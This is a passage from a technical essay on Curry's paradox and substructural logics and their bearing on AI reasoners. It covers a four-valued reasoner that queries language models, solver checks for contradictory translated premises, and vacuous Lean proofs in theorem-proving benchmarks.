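Dropping contraction also does not block the derivation from the original ward file, E1 to E6, because that derivation uses premises (1), (2) and (3) only once each. The logic in which Nicolai and colleagues prove their result allows unused assumptions, and in that logic a contradiction still proves everything. To deal with the file as well as K, a designer would have to restrict unused assumptions too. *Paradoxes and Structural Rules* treats whether adding unused assumptions is legitimate as a central question for paraconsistency, separate from how to stop a paradox.

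### Restoring contraction where it does no harm

Linear logic drops contraction and doesn't allow unused assumptions, but it restores both for statements marked with "!" in front. A reasoner can use a marked statement any number of times, or not at all. If (4) were marked, the clerk could use it more than once and send Ben home.

The mark can also appear inside a Curry sentence. Let K! be "if !(K! is true), then the Moon is made of cheese". The marked assumption may be used twice, so the step at Q4 is allowed. The resulting proof that K! is true depends on no assumptions, so it can be repeated at will, and the rules let us mark its conclusion. Modus ponens then proves that the Moon is made of cheese. If the truth rules cover every sentence, the language can't contain this mark. *The Antinomy of the Liar* (2022) reports that defenders of the contraction-free approach accept this and deny that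 any such connective exists. It concludes that a paradox-free language has to be "pedantic".

A less ambitious rule would allow repeated use only for statements that don't mention truth. It would permit reuse of all the ward premises and still block Q4, since T mentions truth. But it would also block harmless arguments that use "what the nurse said is true" twice.

Contraction can return even without linear logic's marks. In Elia Zardini's contraction-free theory of truth, "everything is F" works like an endless multiplicative conjunction: this is F, and that is F, and so on. In "everything is such that the pharmacy is open", the quantifier "everything" is idle because it binds no variable, so on Zardini's reading the sentence supplies endless copies of "the pharmacy is open". Nicolai and colleagues show that idle quantifiers can replace linear logic's marks and even recover all of classical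 logic. Other researchers had already found that Zardini's theory becomes inconsistent when given natural rules for idle quantifiers.

Repeating "if" can have the same effect. In the three-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, statements have the value 1, ½ or 0, and "if A then B" has the value 1 unless A's value is higher than B's, in which case it loses the difference. K is harmless here, since it can have the value ½. But consider K₂, "if K₂ is true, then, if K₂ is true, the Moon is made of cheese". If the Moon claim has the value 0, no value for K₂ works:

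| Suppose K₂ has the value | Then what K₂ says has the value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |

Moh pointed out in 1954 that the conditional "if A, then, if A, then B" contracts even though the logic's own "if" doesn't. The designer therefore has to check the conditional she had in mind and every other conditional that users can build from it.

### Restricting "if" instead

Hartry Field, Jc Beall and Daniel Nolan have each defended theories that let a reasoner use an assumption freely but restrict conditional proof. In these theories, "the Moon is made of cheese" still follows from "K is true" (C3), but the reasoner cannot infer from this that "if K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese", so the derivation stops at C4.

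That sounds odd, but one way to make sense of it uses impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be. An argument is valid if no possible world makes its premises true and its conclusion untrue. A conditional is true only if no world, possible or impossible, makes its "if" part true and its "then" part untrue. No possible world makes "K is true" true and the Moon claim untrue, but an impossible one does, so the argument is valid and the conditional is not true. Whether "if" in English depends on impossible worlds is a separate question.

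Restricting these rules limits hypothetical reasoning. For example, a clerk might suppose that the pharmacy is open on Sunday, work out that Ben will then get his medicine, and conclude "if the pharmacy is open on Sunday, Ben gets his medicine". In a theory like Kripke's, where the problems come from statements that have no truth value, the clerk can still draw this conclusion when the supposition is definitely true or false. The restriction therefore blocks very little of the clerk's reasoning, provided someone can tell which suppositions are definitely true or false.

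*Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) instead keeps conditional proof. It evaluates a conditional across a whole class of models, only some of which have to treat "A is true" and A as interchangeable. In the others, "true" keeps only some of its usual properties, so substituting K for "K is true" inside a conditional is not always allowed. Keeping conditional proof this way gives up part of what people wanted when they refused to restrict truth.

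Beall later defended giving up modus ponens, as LP does. He argues that logic governs which combinations of statements a person may accept and reject, and that a principle weaker than modus ponens can do this for conditionals. In LP, the clerk can still draw only the hedged conclusion about Ben's medicine, unless something else restores the unhedged one.

### Refusing to join two derivations

David Ripley accepts C1 to C5. He also accepts that the claim about the Moon follows from "K is true". But he rejects transitivity, the principle that lets a reasoner chain these results to reach C6.

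His argument depends on what "follows" means. Suppose "B follows from A" means only that accepting A and rejecting B would be incoherent, and "A is provable" means that rejecting A would be incoherent. Then rejecting "K is true" is incoherent, and so is accepting it while rejecting the claim about the Moon. But a person can still coherently reject the claim about the Moon, as long as she neither accepts nor rejects "K is true".

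Ripley's approach neatly describes how people treat K, but it weakens the meaning of "provable". A proof usually entitles someone to assert its conclusion and build on it, whereas here it only rules out denying it. As in Tennant's core logic, saved conclusions are risky to reuse, because two acceptable proofs may not combine into one.

*Paradoxes and Structural Rules* suggests restricting identity, so that the derivation never gets past Q1. A reasoner may start from "A follows from A" only when no rules introduce A from something else. For an ordinary compound such as "the pharmacy is open and Ben gets his medicine", we can still derive the identity by starting from its parts and building up. The truth rules introduce "K is true" from K, so we have to start from K's parts, but one of those is "K is true", so we never reach a starting point. This is close to Kripke's idea of groundedness,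 but it restricts proofs rather than the word "true".

### A sentence about validity

All these repairs can be tested on a sentence that contains neither "if" nor "true":

J: The argument from J to "the Moon is made of cheese" is valid.

- J1. Suppose J. (assumption)
- J2. The argument from J to the Moon claim is valid. (J1, since this is what J says)
- J3. The Moon is made of cheese. (J1 and J2, since a valid argument with a true premise has a true conclusion)
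- J4. The argument from J to the Moon claim is valid. (J1 to J3 are such an argument)
- J5. J. (J4, since this is what J says)
- J6. The Moon is made of cheese. (J4 and J5, as in J3)

Beall and Murzi (2011), in *Two flavors of Curry's paradox*, argue that solving the usual paradox doesn't automatically solve the version about validity. Restricting conditional proof for "if" doesn't restrict J4. To block J4, someone would have to say that we can correctly derive B from A even though the argument from A to B is not valid. Someone who gave up modus ponens would have to say that we may accept the premises of a valid argument but refuse to accept its conclusion. Both replies seem to get the meaning of "valid" wrong.

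J3, however, uses J1 twice, so a logic without contraction blocks it. Contraction is a *structural* rule, which governs how assumptions combine regardless of the words they contain. Beall and Murzi want a single solution to K and J, and conclude that it may have to lie in the structure of validity. Giving up transitivity is also a structural change, and it blocks J6.

The argument depends on the two rules for "valid", and both are open to doubt. Suppose "valid" means valid by logic alone. J2 relies on the content of J, which is not a fact of logic, so J1 to J3 don't show that the argument is logically valid, and J4 fails. *On Adding a Validity Predicate to PA* (2011) makes the related point that if "valid" means derivable in ordinary first-order logic, then under certain conditions a theory with a validity predicate can be interpreted in arithmetic, so it is consistent if arithmetic is. Field,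 in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, also concludes that a substructural logic is unnecessary.

Beall and Murzi's defenders can reply that "valid" here has the broader meaning "follows by the rules of this very theory", including its rules for "valid". That does bring the paradox back. But Löb's theorem already gives reason to doubt step J3 for such a predicate, since in arithmetic we can't generally infer A from "A is provable". A theory might also express validity only for a weaker theory below it, as in Tarski's hierarchy. *Fixed Points for Consequence Relations* (Meadows, 2014) instead extends Kripke's construction from truth to validity.

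The structural solutions also have problems with J. If validity means that truth is preserved in every possible situation, repeating a premise can't affect whether an argument is valid. *The Antinomy of the Liar* accepts this consequence and says that giving up contraction requires a new account of validity. Ripley's approach still allows J1 to J3. The Moon claim therefore follows from J, which is what J says, so J is true and has an absurd consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a 2023 result by Porter, who builds a version of J about inferences between inferences that neither structural solution resolves.

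J gives a reason to doubt that repairing "if" alone is enough, but it doesn't show that contraction must be rejected. The pattern K and J share gives some reason to want a single solution to both, but different rules can be at fault in each if there are good reasons for rejecting each rule.

### Judging a whole proof

Frederic Fitch, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, left the individual rules mostly alone and restricted how they could appear together in a proof. His restrictions target Curry's original version, about properties. Let *h* be the property of having oneself only if the Moon is made of cheese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "special restriction" and his "restriction on nonrecurrence" both allow a proof of "if *h* has *h*, then the Moon is made of cheese" (corresponding to C4). They forbid extending that proof to "*h* has *h*" (corresponding to C5) because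 of features of the proof as a whole, so a checker that looks only at the latest line and the lines it cites can't enforce them. The restrictions also limit which properties behave as their definitions say, which puts Fitch closer to Tarski than to the logicians who drop contraction. Rogerson's *Natural deduction and Curry's paradox* critically examines Fitch's restrictions, along with a proposal by Dag Prawitz.

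### Rules for a program that can refer to its own rules

In *Stability and Paradox in Algorithmic Logic*, Aitken and Barrett (2005) start with algorithms that can take any algorithm as input, including themselves, and ask which logical rules hold for statements about them. A basic statement has the form "this algorithm, run on this input, halts with this output." It is false if the algorithm halts with a different output or never halts.

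The rules are algorithms too, and a "library" is a list of them. "If A then B" means that B can be deduced from A using the library, and "not A" means that a fixed false statement, F, can be deduced from A. A library is valid if its rules never lead from true statements to a false one.

Suppose a program searches for a deduction of F from a statement Q and outputs 1 if it finds one, where Q says that this same program outputs 1. Aitken and Barrett show that the library can safely include the rules that lead from Q to "if Q then F" and back. If the library also contains modus ponens, the program can deduce "if Q then F" from Q, and then deduce F. It therefore halts and outputs 1, which makes Q true. But F is false, so the library's rules have led from a true statement to a false one.

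Modus ponens is always safe for reasoning about a library of valid rules. If B can be deduced from A by those rules, and A is true, then B is true. The trouble starts when we add modus ponens to the library itself, because that changes what can be deduced, and so changes what "if" means.

Aitken and Barrett find eleven rules that form what they call a stable base. Any library that contains them is valid if its other rules are. They include disjunction introduction, the usual rules for "and", and the step from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C". Conditional proof holds as well. Fourteen traditional rules are "paradoxical", meaning that no stable base can contain them. Several have a safe relative:

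| Paradoxical | Safe relative |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens for the library that contains it | Modus ponens for a fixed, valid, earlier library |
| Disjunctive syllogism, where "not A" means that F can be deduced from A | Disjunctive syllogism, where "not A" means that A's algorithm halted with a different output |
| From "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" to C | The same step, after running a check that both conditionals are true |

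The check in the last row works because it has to finish before the rule produces C. If the rule ever produced a falsehood, it would have relied on a shorter deduction that also went from a truth to a falsehood. That deduction would have relied on an even shorter one, and deductions can't keep getting shorter forever. In the ward file, the second row means that "Ana has not been screened" is safer to reason from when it is based on a completed search of the screening records than when it is based only on the opposite having led to trouble.

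The results are about exact algorithms, and a language model's habits of inference are not a library in this sense. The results apply more directly to an agent that adds rules to its own prover. Such an agent can safely trust an earlier, valid version of its prover but not the current one, as with Löb's theorem.

### What a reasoner in words would have to record

A reasoner that does without contraction has to count how many times it uses each assumption. Proof formats don't usually record this. Halvorson, in *Dependency and Scope*, compares E. J. Lemmon's style of proof, in which each line lists the assumptions it rests on, with Fitch's, in which lines carry no such list. Even Lemmon's list would show only that C3 rests on C1, not that it uses C1 twice. The labels in de Kleer's truth maintenance system also leave out the count. Counts multiply when a result is reused. If a saved result used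 an assumption twice, and a later argument uses that result three times, the argument has used the assumption six times. A model that writes in prose would also have to recognize when "the pharmacy is open" and "the dispensary hasn't closed" are the same assumption in different words.

Restricting conditional proof requires less bookkeeping than restricting modus ponens. When the model moves from "suppose A" to "if A then B", it has to check whether A has a settled truth value, or at least whether the steps in between used the truth rules. Restricting modus ponens requires checking whether the "if" part of the conditional might be both true and false.

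To apply Ripley's or Fitch's restrictions, the model has to keep the derivation behind each conclusion and inspect the combined proof before it joins two derivations. Even an exact list of assumptions is not enough. A summary such as "we have already shown that K is true" leaves out the derivation that the model would need to inspect.

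## A four-valued reasoner that consults a language model

A language model that reasons in prose keeps no reliable record of which assumptions it has used. A designer can avoid this problem by having an ordinary program do all the reasoning and query the model only about individual facts. The model's answers may still be wrong, or contradict the file or each other, so the program needs a logic that tolerates contradictions.

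Nuel Belnap described a program like this in 1977, in *How a Computer Should Think*. He imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several people. Each of them is usually reliable, but they sometimes contradict each other, and the computer can't tell who is right. For every simple statement, the computer records separately whether anyone has called it true and whether anyone has called it false. These two records give the four values of Belnap-Dunn logic. If two clerks disagree about whether Ana has been screened, the value is "both", and the computer reports the disagreement without trying to settle it.

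*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, by Bradley Allen and four colleagues, makes a language model one of these informants. The September 2025 conference version contained the theory and some tests of factual accuracy. Allen and colleagues added a working reasoner for the 2026 journal version.

### Asking the model twice

The program queries the model only about atomic statements, which contain no "not", "and", "or" or "if". For example, the program writes "Valium is a sedative" as Sedative(valium). It sends each statement to the model in two prompts. The first is for verifying the statement, and the model has to end its reply with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". The second is for refuting it, and the reply has to end with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". The program runs each prompt three times and takes the majority answer.

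| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | both |
| no | no | neither |

The second prompt is necessary because failing to verify a statement is different from refuting it, and a single true-or-false question would hide the difference. In one of the paper's examples, the model neither verifies nor refutes the statement that America was discovered in 1492. It doesn't verify the statement because people already lived there, and it doesn't refute it because the date is right from a European point of view.

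Strictly, the logic has nine values, because each half of the pair has three possible values, one of which is "undefined". A half is undefined when the reply contains none of the required phrases, perhaps because the connection timed out. None of the 14,400 evaluations in the tests produced an undefined half, so in practice there were four values.

The same prompt can get a different answer on another day, and a proof can't use a statement whose value changes halfway through. The program therefore stores the first result for each statement and reuses it.

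### Combining the answers

The reasoner uses a quantified version of Angell's logic of analytic containment from Thomas Ferguson's *Tableaux and Restricted Quantification for Systems Related to Weak Kleene Logic* (2021). Ferguson had in mind its use in programs that record what a person believes or wants, since people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs in classical logic.

"Not" swaps the two halves of a pair. If the model can refute "Valium is nonaddictive" but can't verify it, then "Valium is not nonaddictive" counts as verified and not refuted. "And" and "or" follow the Belnap-Dunn tables when both parts are defined. If either part is undefined, so is the compound.

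General rules have the form "every P is Q". Leaving undefined values aside, the logic treats them as follows:

- "Every P is Q" is verified when everything verified to be P is also verified to be Q.
- "Every P is Q" is refuted when something is verified to be P and refuted as Q.

A penguin that is verified to be a bird and refuted as a flier therefore refutes "every bird flies". A rule can also be both verified and refuted, for example if only one thing is verified to be P and the claim that it is Q is both verified and refuted. If the rule is verified and Ana is verified to be P, then she is verified to be Q, so modus ponens is valid for these rules. Modus tollens is not valid for them, just as it is not valid for LP's modus ponens conditional.

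To test whether a conclusion follows, the reasoner builds a tableau, which is a systematic search for a counterexample. It starts by marking the premises as verified and the conclusion as not verified. It then breaks compound statements into their parts, splitting the tableau into branches wherever there are alternatives. A branch closes when a statement on it has two incompatible marks. If every branch closes, there is no counterexample and the conclusion follows.

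The treatment of negation prevents explosion. The program rewrites "Ana has not been screened" as Screened\*(ana), where the star means that her screening is refuted. According to the software's documentation, Allen's *wKrQ* (2025), a statement and its starred counterpart can both be true on one branch without closing it. To test E6, the last step of the explosion derivation, the tableau assumes "Ana has been screened or the Moon is made of cheese" and "Ana has not been screened", and marks the Moon claim as not verified. Any branch on which the Moon claim is verified closes. But a branch on which Ana's screening is verified stays open, because Screened(ana) doesn't clash with Screened\*(ana). That open branch is a counterexample, so disjunctive syllogism fails and the reasoner can't derive the Moon claim.

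The logic also rejects E4, the step that introduces the Moon, but only because the Moon claim might be undefined. With the four values the tests produced, E4 would succeed, and only the failure of disjunctive syllogism would stop the derivation.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The words "sound and complete" in the paper's title refer to this tableau method. Ferguson had already proved that it derives a conclusion exactly when every assignment of pairs that verifies the premises also verifies the conclusion. Allen and colleagues prove that this still holds when a language model supplies the pairs.

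The proof is short. Whatever the model answers, its stored answers form one of the assignments that Ferguson's theorems already cover. Conversely, any assignment could be in the store, because someone could enter it by hand first, and the program would then never call the model. The two classes of assignments are therefore the same, and so are the valid arguments.

This proof requires the answers to stay fixed but not to be correct, so it would also hold if the program tossed coins and stored the results. If the premises are verified under the stored answers, anything the reasoner derives from them is verified too. Neither theorem is evidence that a stored answer is true, for example that Valium is a sedative.

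The working program also has a step that the theorems don't cover. When a user asserted that Socrates is a pig, the program queried GPT-4o, which refuted the statement, and the program then added the denial, which doesn't follow from anything the user had entered. The simplest approach is to treat such additions as extra premises supplied by the model. The theorems then apply to everything derived from these premises, and the user has to decide whether to trust them.

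### How accurately the models verified and refuted

In May 2025, Allen and colleagues tested the paired questions on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half of them with correct answers. One set came from GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the other from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions on many subjects. They tested three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout). For comparison, the models also answered a single true-or-false question about each pair.

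The program gave a verdict when a pair's value was "true" or "false", and otherwise abstained. Coverage is the share of pairs that received a verdict. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

| Questions | Models | F1, paired questions | Coverage, paired questions | F1, single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 |
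| GPQA | smaller | 0.608 | 50% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA | larger | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.624 | 50% | 0.570 |

The paired questions scored about 6 points higher on average, but on only a little over half of the pairs, because the program abstained on the rest. The single question was scored on all of them. Almost any sensible way of skipping hard cases would raise the score, so a fairer comparison would let the single-question method abstain equally often, for example when the model's confidence was low. Allen and colleagues reply that models' confidence scores are often unreliable, and that the paired questions also show why the program abstained. "Both" means that the model's answers conflict, and "neither" means that it has no evidence. This information is useful, but it doesn't show that the paired questions are better at selecting which cases to skip.

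They also claim that the result supports the philosopher Ian Rumfitt's view that understanding a statement requires knowing separately when to assert it and when to deny it. It is hard to see how better scores on half of a quiz could be evidence for a theory of meaning.

Even the larger models were often wrong on the pairs where the program gave a definite answer. These errors are more worrying for a reasoner, because it treats a wrong "true" like any other fact. The models are several generations old, so current ones may well do better.

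About 30% of the pairs came out as "both". Allen and colleagues attribute this to contradictions in the model's knowledge, but their detailed figures suggest that much of it came from the prompts. GPT-4o gave "both" for 5.8% of the SimpleQA pairs with short, direct prompts, and for 56% with longer prompts that included instructions to reason in steps. The share rose for all six models on both sets of questions. One of the longer prompts requires direct evidence for the answer, and the other requires an affirmative case against it. A model that follows both instructions will often produce arguments for each side even if its knowledge isn't contradictory.

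The results also varied by model family. With the longer prompts on SimpleQA, the GPT models gave "both" for 59% of the pairs and almost never gave "neither". The Claude models gave "both" for about 20% and "neither" for about 30%. So replacing one model with another could change which statements are reported as disputed for a file that nobody has edited.

### Ninety-two gluts about medicines

For the journal version, Allen and colleagues built a knowledge base about the safety of medicines. It has 228 asserted statements, made up of 28 general rules and 200 particular facts, such as that Valium is a benzodiazepine. Some of the rules are deliberately false. The program applied the rules to the facts until nothing new followed. This gave 712 further statements, and the program asked GPT-4o about each of them.

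One glut arose like this:

1. A deliberately false rule states that every benzodiazepine is nonaddictive.
2. The knowledge base contains Benzodiazepine(valium).
3. The program derives Nonaddictive(valium).
4. GPT-4o can't verify this statement and can refute it.
5. The program adds Nonaddictive\*(valium), and the statement becomes a glut.

The program found 92 gluts. The largest group came from a rule that opioids are nonaddictive, which GPT-4o refuted for all 25 opioids. Others concerned the safety of beta-blockers for people with asthma (11) and of fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, for children (7). The tableau still had an open branch, so the 940 statements could all hold at once in this logic. In classical logic, the same statements with GPT-4o's refutations added would have entailed every statement.

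However, the contradictions came from the model. Nonaddictive(valium) didn't contradict anything in the knowledge base until the program added GPT-4o's refutation. A classical system could have kept GPT-4o's answers in a separate list and reported every disagreement, with no risk of explosion. Applying general rules to particular facts is also safe in itself, because each application yields only the rule's stated conclusion. The paraconsistent logic makes it possible to put both sides in one theory and reason from them together. Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoners to future work, including how often those reasoners would become trivial.

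The demonstration is also an easy test of the model, since warnings about opioids and Valium are common in medical writing. Judging how well the method finds errors would require knowing how many false statements the planted rules produced, how many of those GPT-4o missed, and how often it refuted true statements.

Calls to the model took up nearly all the running time. Deriving the 712 statements took 0.006 seconds, while asking the model about them took 4,272 calls and 463 seconds. The whole run took just under 13 minutes. Each statement needs six calls, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of statements, but the calls can run in parallel. Allen and colleagues estimate that making 50 calls at a time would have cut the 463 seconds to under 10.

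### The ward file in this system

The ward premises fit the system once somebody writes them as formulas. Premise (2) can become "everyone on the ward list has been screened", and premise (5) "every open pharmacy supplies Ben's medicine". Both rules are broader than what the hospital wrote. They have to be general rules rather than statements of the form "not A, or B", because modus ponens fails for statements of that form, as it does in LP.

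The program then derives that Ana has been screened and that Ben gets his medicine, and asks the model about both. A model that has never heard of Ana or Ben should answer "neither". That gives the following results:

| Statement | From the file | Likely answer from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gets his medicine | derived | neither | yes |
| Ana has been screened | derived and denied | neither | disputed |
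| The Moon is made of cheese | nothing | refuted | no, according to the model |

These are good answers, but two of them need care. In the medication demonstration, the program derived that aspirin is safe for the heart, and GPT-4o answered "neither". The results list this as a gap, although the knowledge base supported the claim. Ben's medicine would probably get the same label. Belnap's computer would treat such a claim as simply true, since one source has affirmed it and none has denied it. A clerk who sees "gap" has to know that the label describes only the model's answer.

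The answer about the Moon would be correct, but it doesn't come from the file. The rules never lead to that statement, so the question would reach the model only if somebody entered the statement or used *wKrQ*'s command for checking factual claims. Someone who wants to know what the file supports should be told that the file has no bearing on the statement, and the program can show this only if it distinguishes what comes from the file from what comes from the model. It does so in the published session with Socrates, where it labels each added line as a logical inference or a refutation by the model.

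The system handles disputes inside the file without the model, since premise (3) supplies Screened\*(ana). But it derives conclusions from disputed statements the same way it does from undisputed ones, so the conclusion about Ben's medicine, which relies on the night porter's entry about the pharmacy, would again not be marked as doubtful.

### Names, repeated questions and the Curry sentence

In tests of the reasoner, the model received statements in formal notation, such as "Nonaddictive(valium)". It can't judge a statement like Addictive(compound7) if it has no information about compound7. For the same reason, it adds little for Ana or any other patient who isn't publicly known. Allen and colleagues suggest adding relevant documents, or other statements from the file, to the prompt. The formulas also have to be correct, because the reasoner treats a mistranslated premise the same way as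 a correct one.

The reasoner can miss a contradiction between differently worded statements, even when the model has information about the subject. It treats Addictive(valium) and Nonaddictive(valium) as unrelated unless a rule connects them. The model could verify both, and the reasoner would find no glut, because it checks for conflicts only between a statement and its starred counterpart.

Storing the answers keeps them stable within a session, but Allen and colleagues acknowledge that another session may produce different ones. A stored mistake remains until someone clears it and queries the model again. Majority voting reduces chance variation, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake all three times.

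Finally, the system has no truth rules, so nothing connects a statement such as True(k) to the sentence K, "if K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese". If a designer added these rules, the liar sentence would cause no trouble, because "not" swaps the two halves of a pair, which leaves the values "both" and "neither" unchanged. But if the "if" in K worked like the system's general rules, K would make the Moon claim provable, as it does with LP's modus ponens conditional. To prevent this, the designer would have to restrict the truth rules or the conditional.

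## Checking translated premises before a solver or proof checker uses them

Most programs that translate language into formulas pass the formulas to a classical solver, not to a four-valued reasoner. A classical solver gives no useful answers about a contradictory file, so the program has to check for contradictions before running any other query. For the ward premises, this check takes one extra call to the solver. It is harder to decide what to do with a file that fails the check and how far to trust one that passes.

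### What the solver returns for the ward premises

A solver returns "sat" if the formulas can all be true together and "unsat" if they cannot. If it can't settle the matter, it returns "unknown" or runs out of time. In a test by refutation, where the program adds a claim's denial to the premises, "unsat" is supposed to mean that the claim follows. Here are the results for the ward premises, and for the same file after someone strikes out (3), "Ana has not been screened":

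| Formulas in the call | All five premises | Without (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and "Ben does not get his medicine" | unsat | unsat |
| Premises and "Ben gets his medicine" | unsat | sat |
| Premises and "Ana has not been screened" | unsat | unsat |
| Premises and "Ana has been screened" | unsat | sat |
| Premises and "the Moon is not made of cheese" | unsat | sat |
| Premises and "the Moon is made of cheese" | unsat | sat |
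| Premises alone | unsat | sat |

In the last column the method works as intended. The claims about Ben and Ana follow because they are consistent with the file and their denials are not. The Moon claim stays open because both it and its denial are consistent with the file. In the middle column every call returns "unsat" because of Ana's entries, so the results are useless.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as entailed only if the premises are satisfiable on their own and adding the claim's denial makes them unsatisfiable. A claim can also be contradicted by the premises, or possible but not forced. Inconsistent premises have a separate status, and another status covers solver calls that end in "unknown", a timeout or an error.

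A program that tests both the claim and its denial doesn't strictly need a separate call to test the premises alone. Any case that makes the premises true also makes either the claim or its denial true, so if both calls return "unsat", no case makes the premises true. Testing the premises alone still takes less computation, because one call covers every question about the file.

### Finding the entries that conflict

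The clerk can't tell from "unsat" alone which entries to check. If the program labels each formula, many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory by itself. The core may include formulas that have no part in the conflict, so the program leaves out one at a time and calls the solver again. Leaving out (1), (2) or (3) from the ward file gives "sat", so all three must stay. Leaving out (4) and (5) still gives "unsat", so both can go. The minimal conflicting set is {1, 2, 3}, which de Kleer's truth maintenance system would record as a nogood. These calls also rule out a second, separate conflict, because removing any one of Ana's entries makes the whole file consistent.

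The right response to a conflict depends on where it came from and what the program is for. If the translation caused it, the program should repair the translation. Someone collecting thousands of formal statements to train a model can simply reject the bad ones. The ward file is contradictory in the original English, and the hospital needs the file, so the program should report the conflict.

The program shouldn't stop there, though. Under Ganguly and colleagues' definitions, the claims about Ben and the Moon are both labeled "inconsistent" because the test covers the whole file. That leaves the question about Ben unanswered, as throwing the file away would. The program could go on to reason from the maximal consistent subsets, or pass the file to a paraconsistent reasoner.

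The program could also look at the cores for each claim. Premises (4) and (5) are consistent with each other and conflict with the denial that Ben gets his medicine, so they support a "yes". Premises (1) and (2) support "yes" for Ana in the same way, and (3) supports "no". No consistent set of premises conflicts with the denial of the Moon claim. This gives the right answer to all three questions, but a solver normally returns one core per call, and for Ben it might return {1, 2, 3}. The program would have to keep calling the solver until it returned a core that included the denial.

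### Training a model to use the solver

The program in these examples makes a fixed series of calls. Ganguly and colleagues instead trained language models to choose the calls. Their Sequent-Prover models, released in October 2026, write complete programs in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for this kind of solver. They run each program in the solver Z3, read the result and revise the program, for up to ten turns.

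A teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, first attempted 1,000 problems from each of three reasoning datasets, usually three times each, and a small set of other problems. Ganguly and colleagues kept an attempt as a demonstration if its final answer was right and at least one of its programs ran, used enough of the problem's words and was more than a stub. They trained the new models to imitate the 10,785 attempts they kept. They then used direct preference optimization to raise the probability of good attempts relative to failed or weakly supported ones.

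Ganguly and colleagues tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem. For the smallest model, which has four billion parameters, the share of correct attempts rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems with all four attempts correct rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest model had little room to improve, and its share of problems with all four attempts correct rose from 97.7% to 98.6%. On the five hard benchmarks they used to compare training recipes, the smallest model got all four attempts right on only 43.9% of the problems.

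These scores don't measure how well the models handle contradictory premises. After training, 35.3% of the smallest model's solver calls returned "unsat", up from 12.3%. Ganguly and colleagues take this as a sign that the model now proves claims instead of mostly checking that they are possible. That is probably right for many problems, but contradictory formulas also return "unsat". Their strictest score requires a correct answer, an "unsat" result and a program that uses the problem's words. It doesn't require a check that the premises are consistent on their own, so a model could meet all three conditions with contradictory formulas if it reached the correct answer some other way.

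In one of the paper's own comparisons, dropping the checks on the content of the programs from the first training stage lowered the share of problems with four correct attempts on the hard benchmarks only from 40.9% to 40.3%. This also suggests that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the formulas.

The direct evidence is two transcripts from the smallest model. In the first, the problem has twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, and the question is whether one of them is huge. The model added the claim to the premises and got "unsat", then added the denial and got "unsat" again. It inferred that the premises might be inconsistent, tested them alone, got a third "unsat" and answered "self-contradiction". The untrained model kept rewriting a program full of syntax errors.

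The second problem asks whether an animal called Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel but don't rule out a rabbit also being a turtle, so the expected answer is "uncertain". The model tested the premises with the claim and then with its negation, and got "sat" both times, which was enough to answer "uncertain". It then added its own assumption that no animal can be of two kinds, and both tests returned "unsat". It tested the enlarged premises alone, found them inconsistent, removed its additions and answered "uncertain". Two transcripts are too few to show how often the model would recover from such a mistake.

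### Proofs that succeed because the hypotheses conflict

Mathematicians have the same problem with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if valid steps lead from the theorem's hypotheses to its goal. Lean's logic is explosive, which means that any statement follows from a contradiction. If someone mistranslates the hypotheses so that they contradict each other, a correct proof can therefore reach the goal by first deriving a falsehood. The kernel correctly accepts such a vacuous proof because the theorem holds as written, but the theorem is useless because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

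Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, ran into this problem when they used a model to translate 869,659 mathematics problems into Lean. One translated theorem assumed that every complex number *z* satisfies *z*² = −1, *z*³ = −1 and *z*⁶ = 1, which fails for *z* = 1. It also assumed tan θ = 2√3 and concluded that θ = 5π/3, although the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3. To catch contradictory premises, they had the model try to prove "False" from each theorem's premises, and discarded the theorem if it succeeded. This check and a filter for overly simple statements left 712,073 statements, of which at least 20% were still incorrect.

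The "False" test can miss a contradiction because the model may not find the proof, and the next stage of the method then hides the failure. Xin and colleagues searched for proofs of each theorem and its negation at the same time, and stopped when either search succeeded. They took a proof of one to show that the other was unprovable, which is true only if the hypotheses are consistent. If the hypotheses are inconsistent, the theorem and its negation are both provable, and the search keeps whichever proof it finds first.

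A very small slip can be enough. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe one from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerns an endless repeating word *W* in the letters a and b, whose shortest period *N* is greater than 2ⁿ. It calls a finite word *U* "ubiquitous" if *W* contains *U* with an a or a b added at either end, in all four combinations, and asks for a proof that there are at least *n* such words. The translator expressed "shortest period" by saying that no natural number below *N* is a period of *W*. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, which gives this proof:

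- G1. No natural number below *N* is a period of *W*. (hypothesis)
- G2. Zero is below *N*. (since *N* is greater than 2ⁿ)
- G3. Zero is not a period of *W*. (G1 and G2)
- G4. Zero is a period of *W*. (moving along by no letters changes nothing)
- G5. *W* has at least *n* ubiquitous words. (G3 and G4, explosion)

The problem is about ubiquitous words, but they appear only in the last line. Requiring the smaller period to be positive removes the contradiction, and CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

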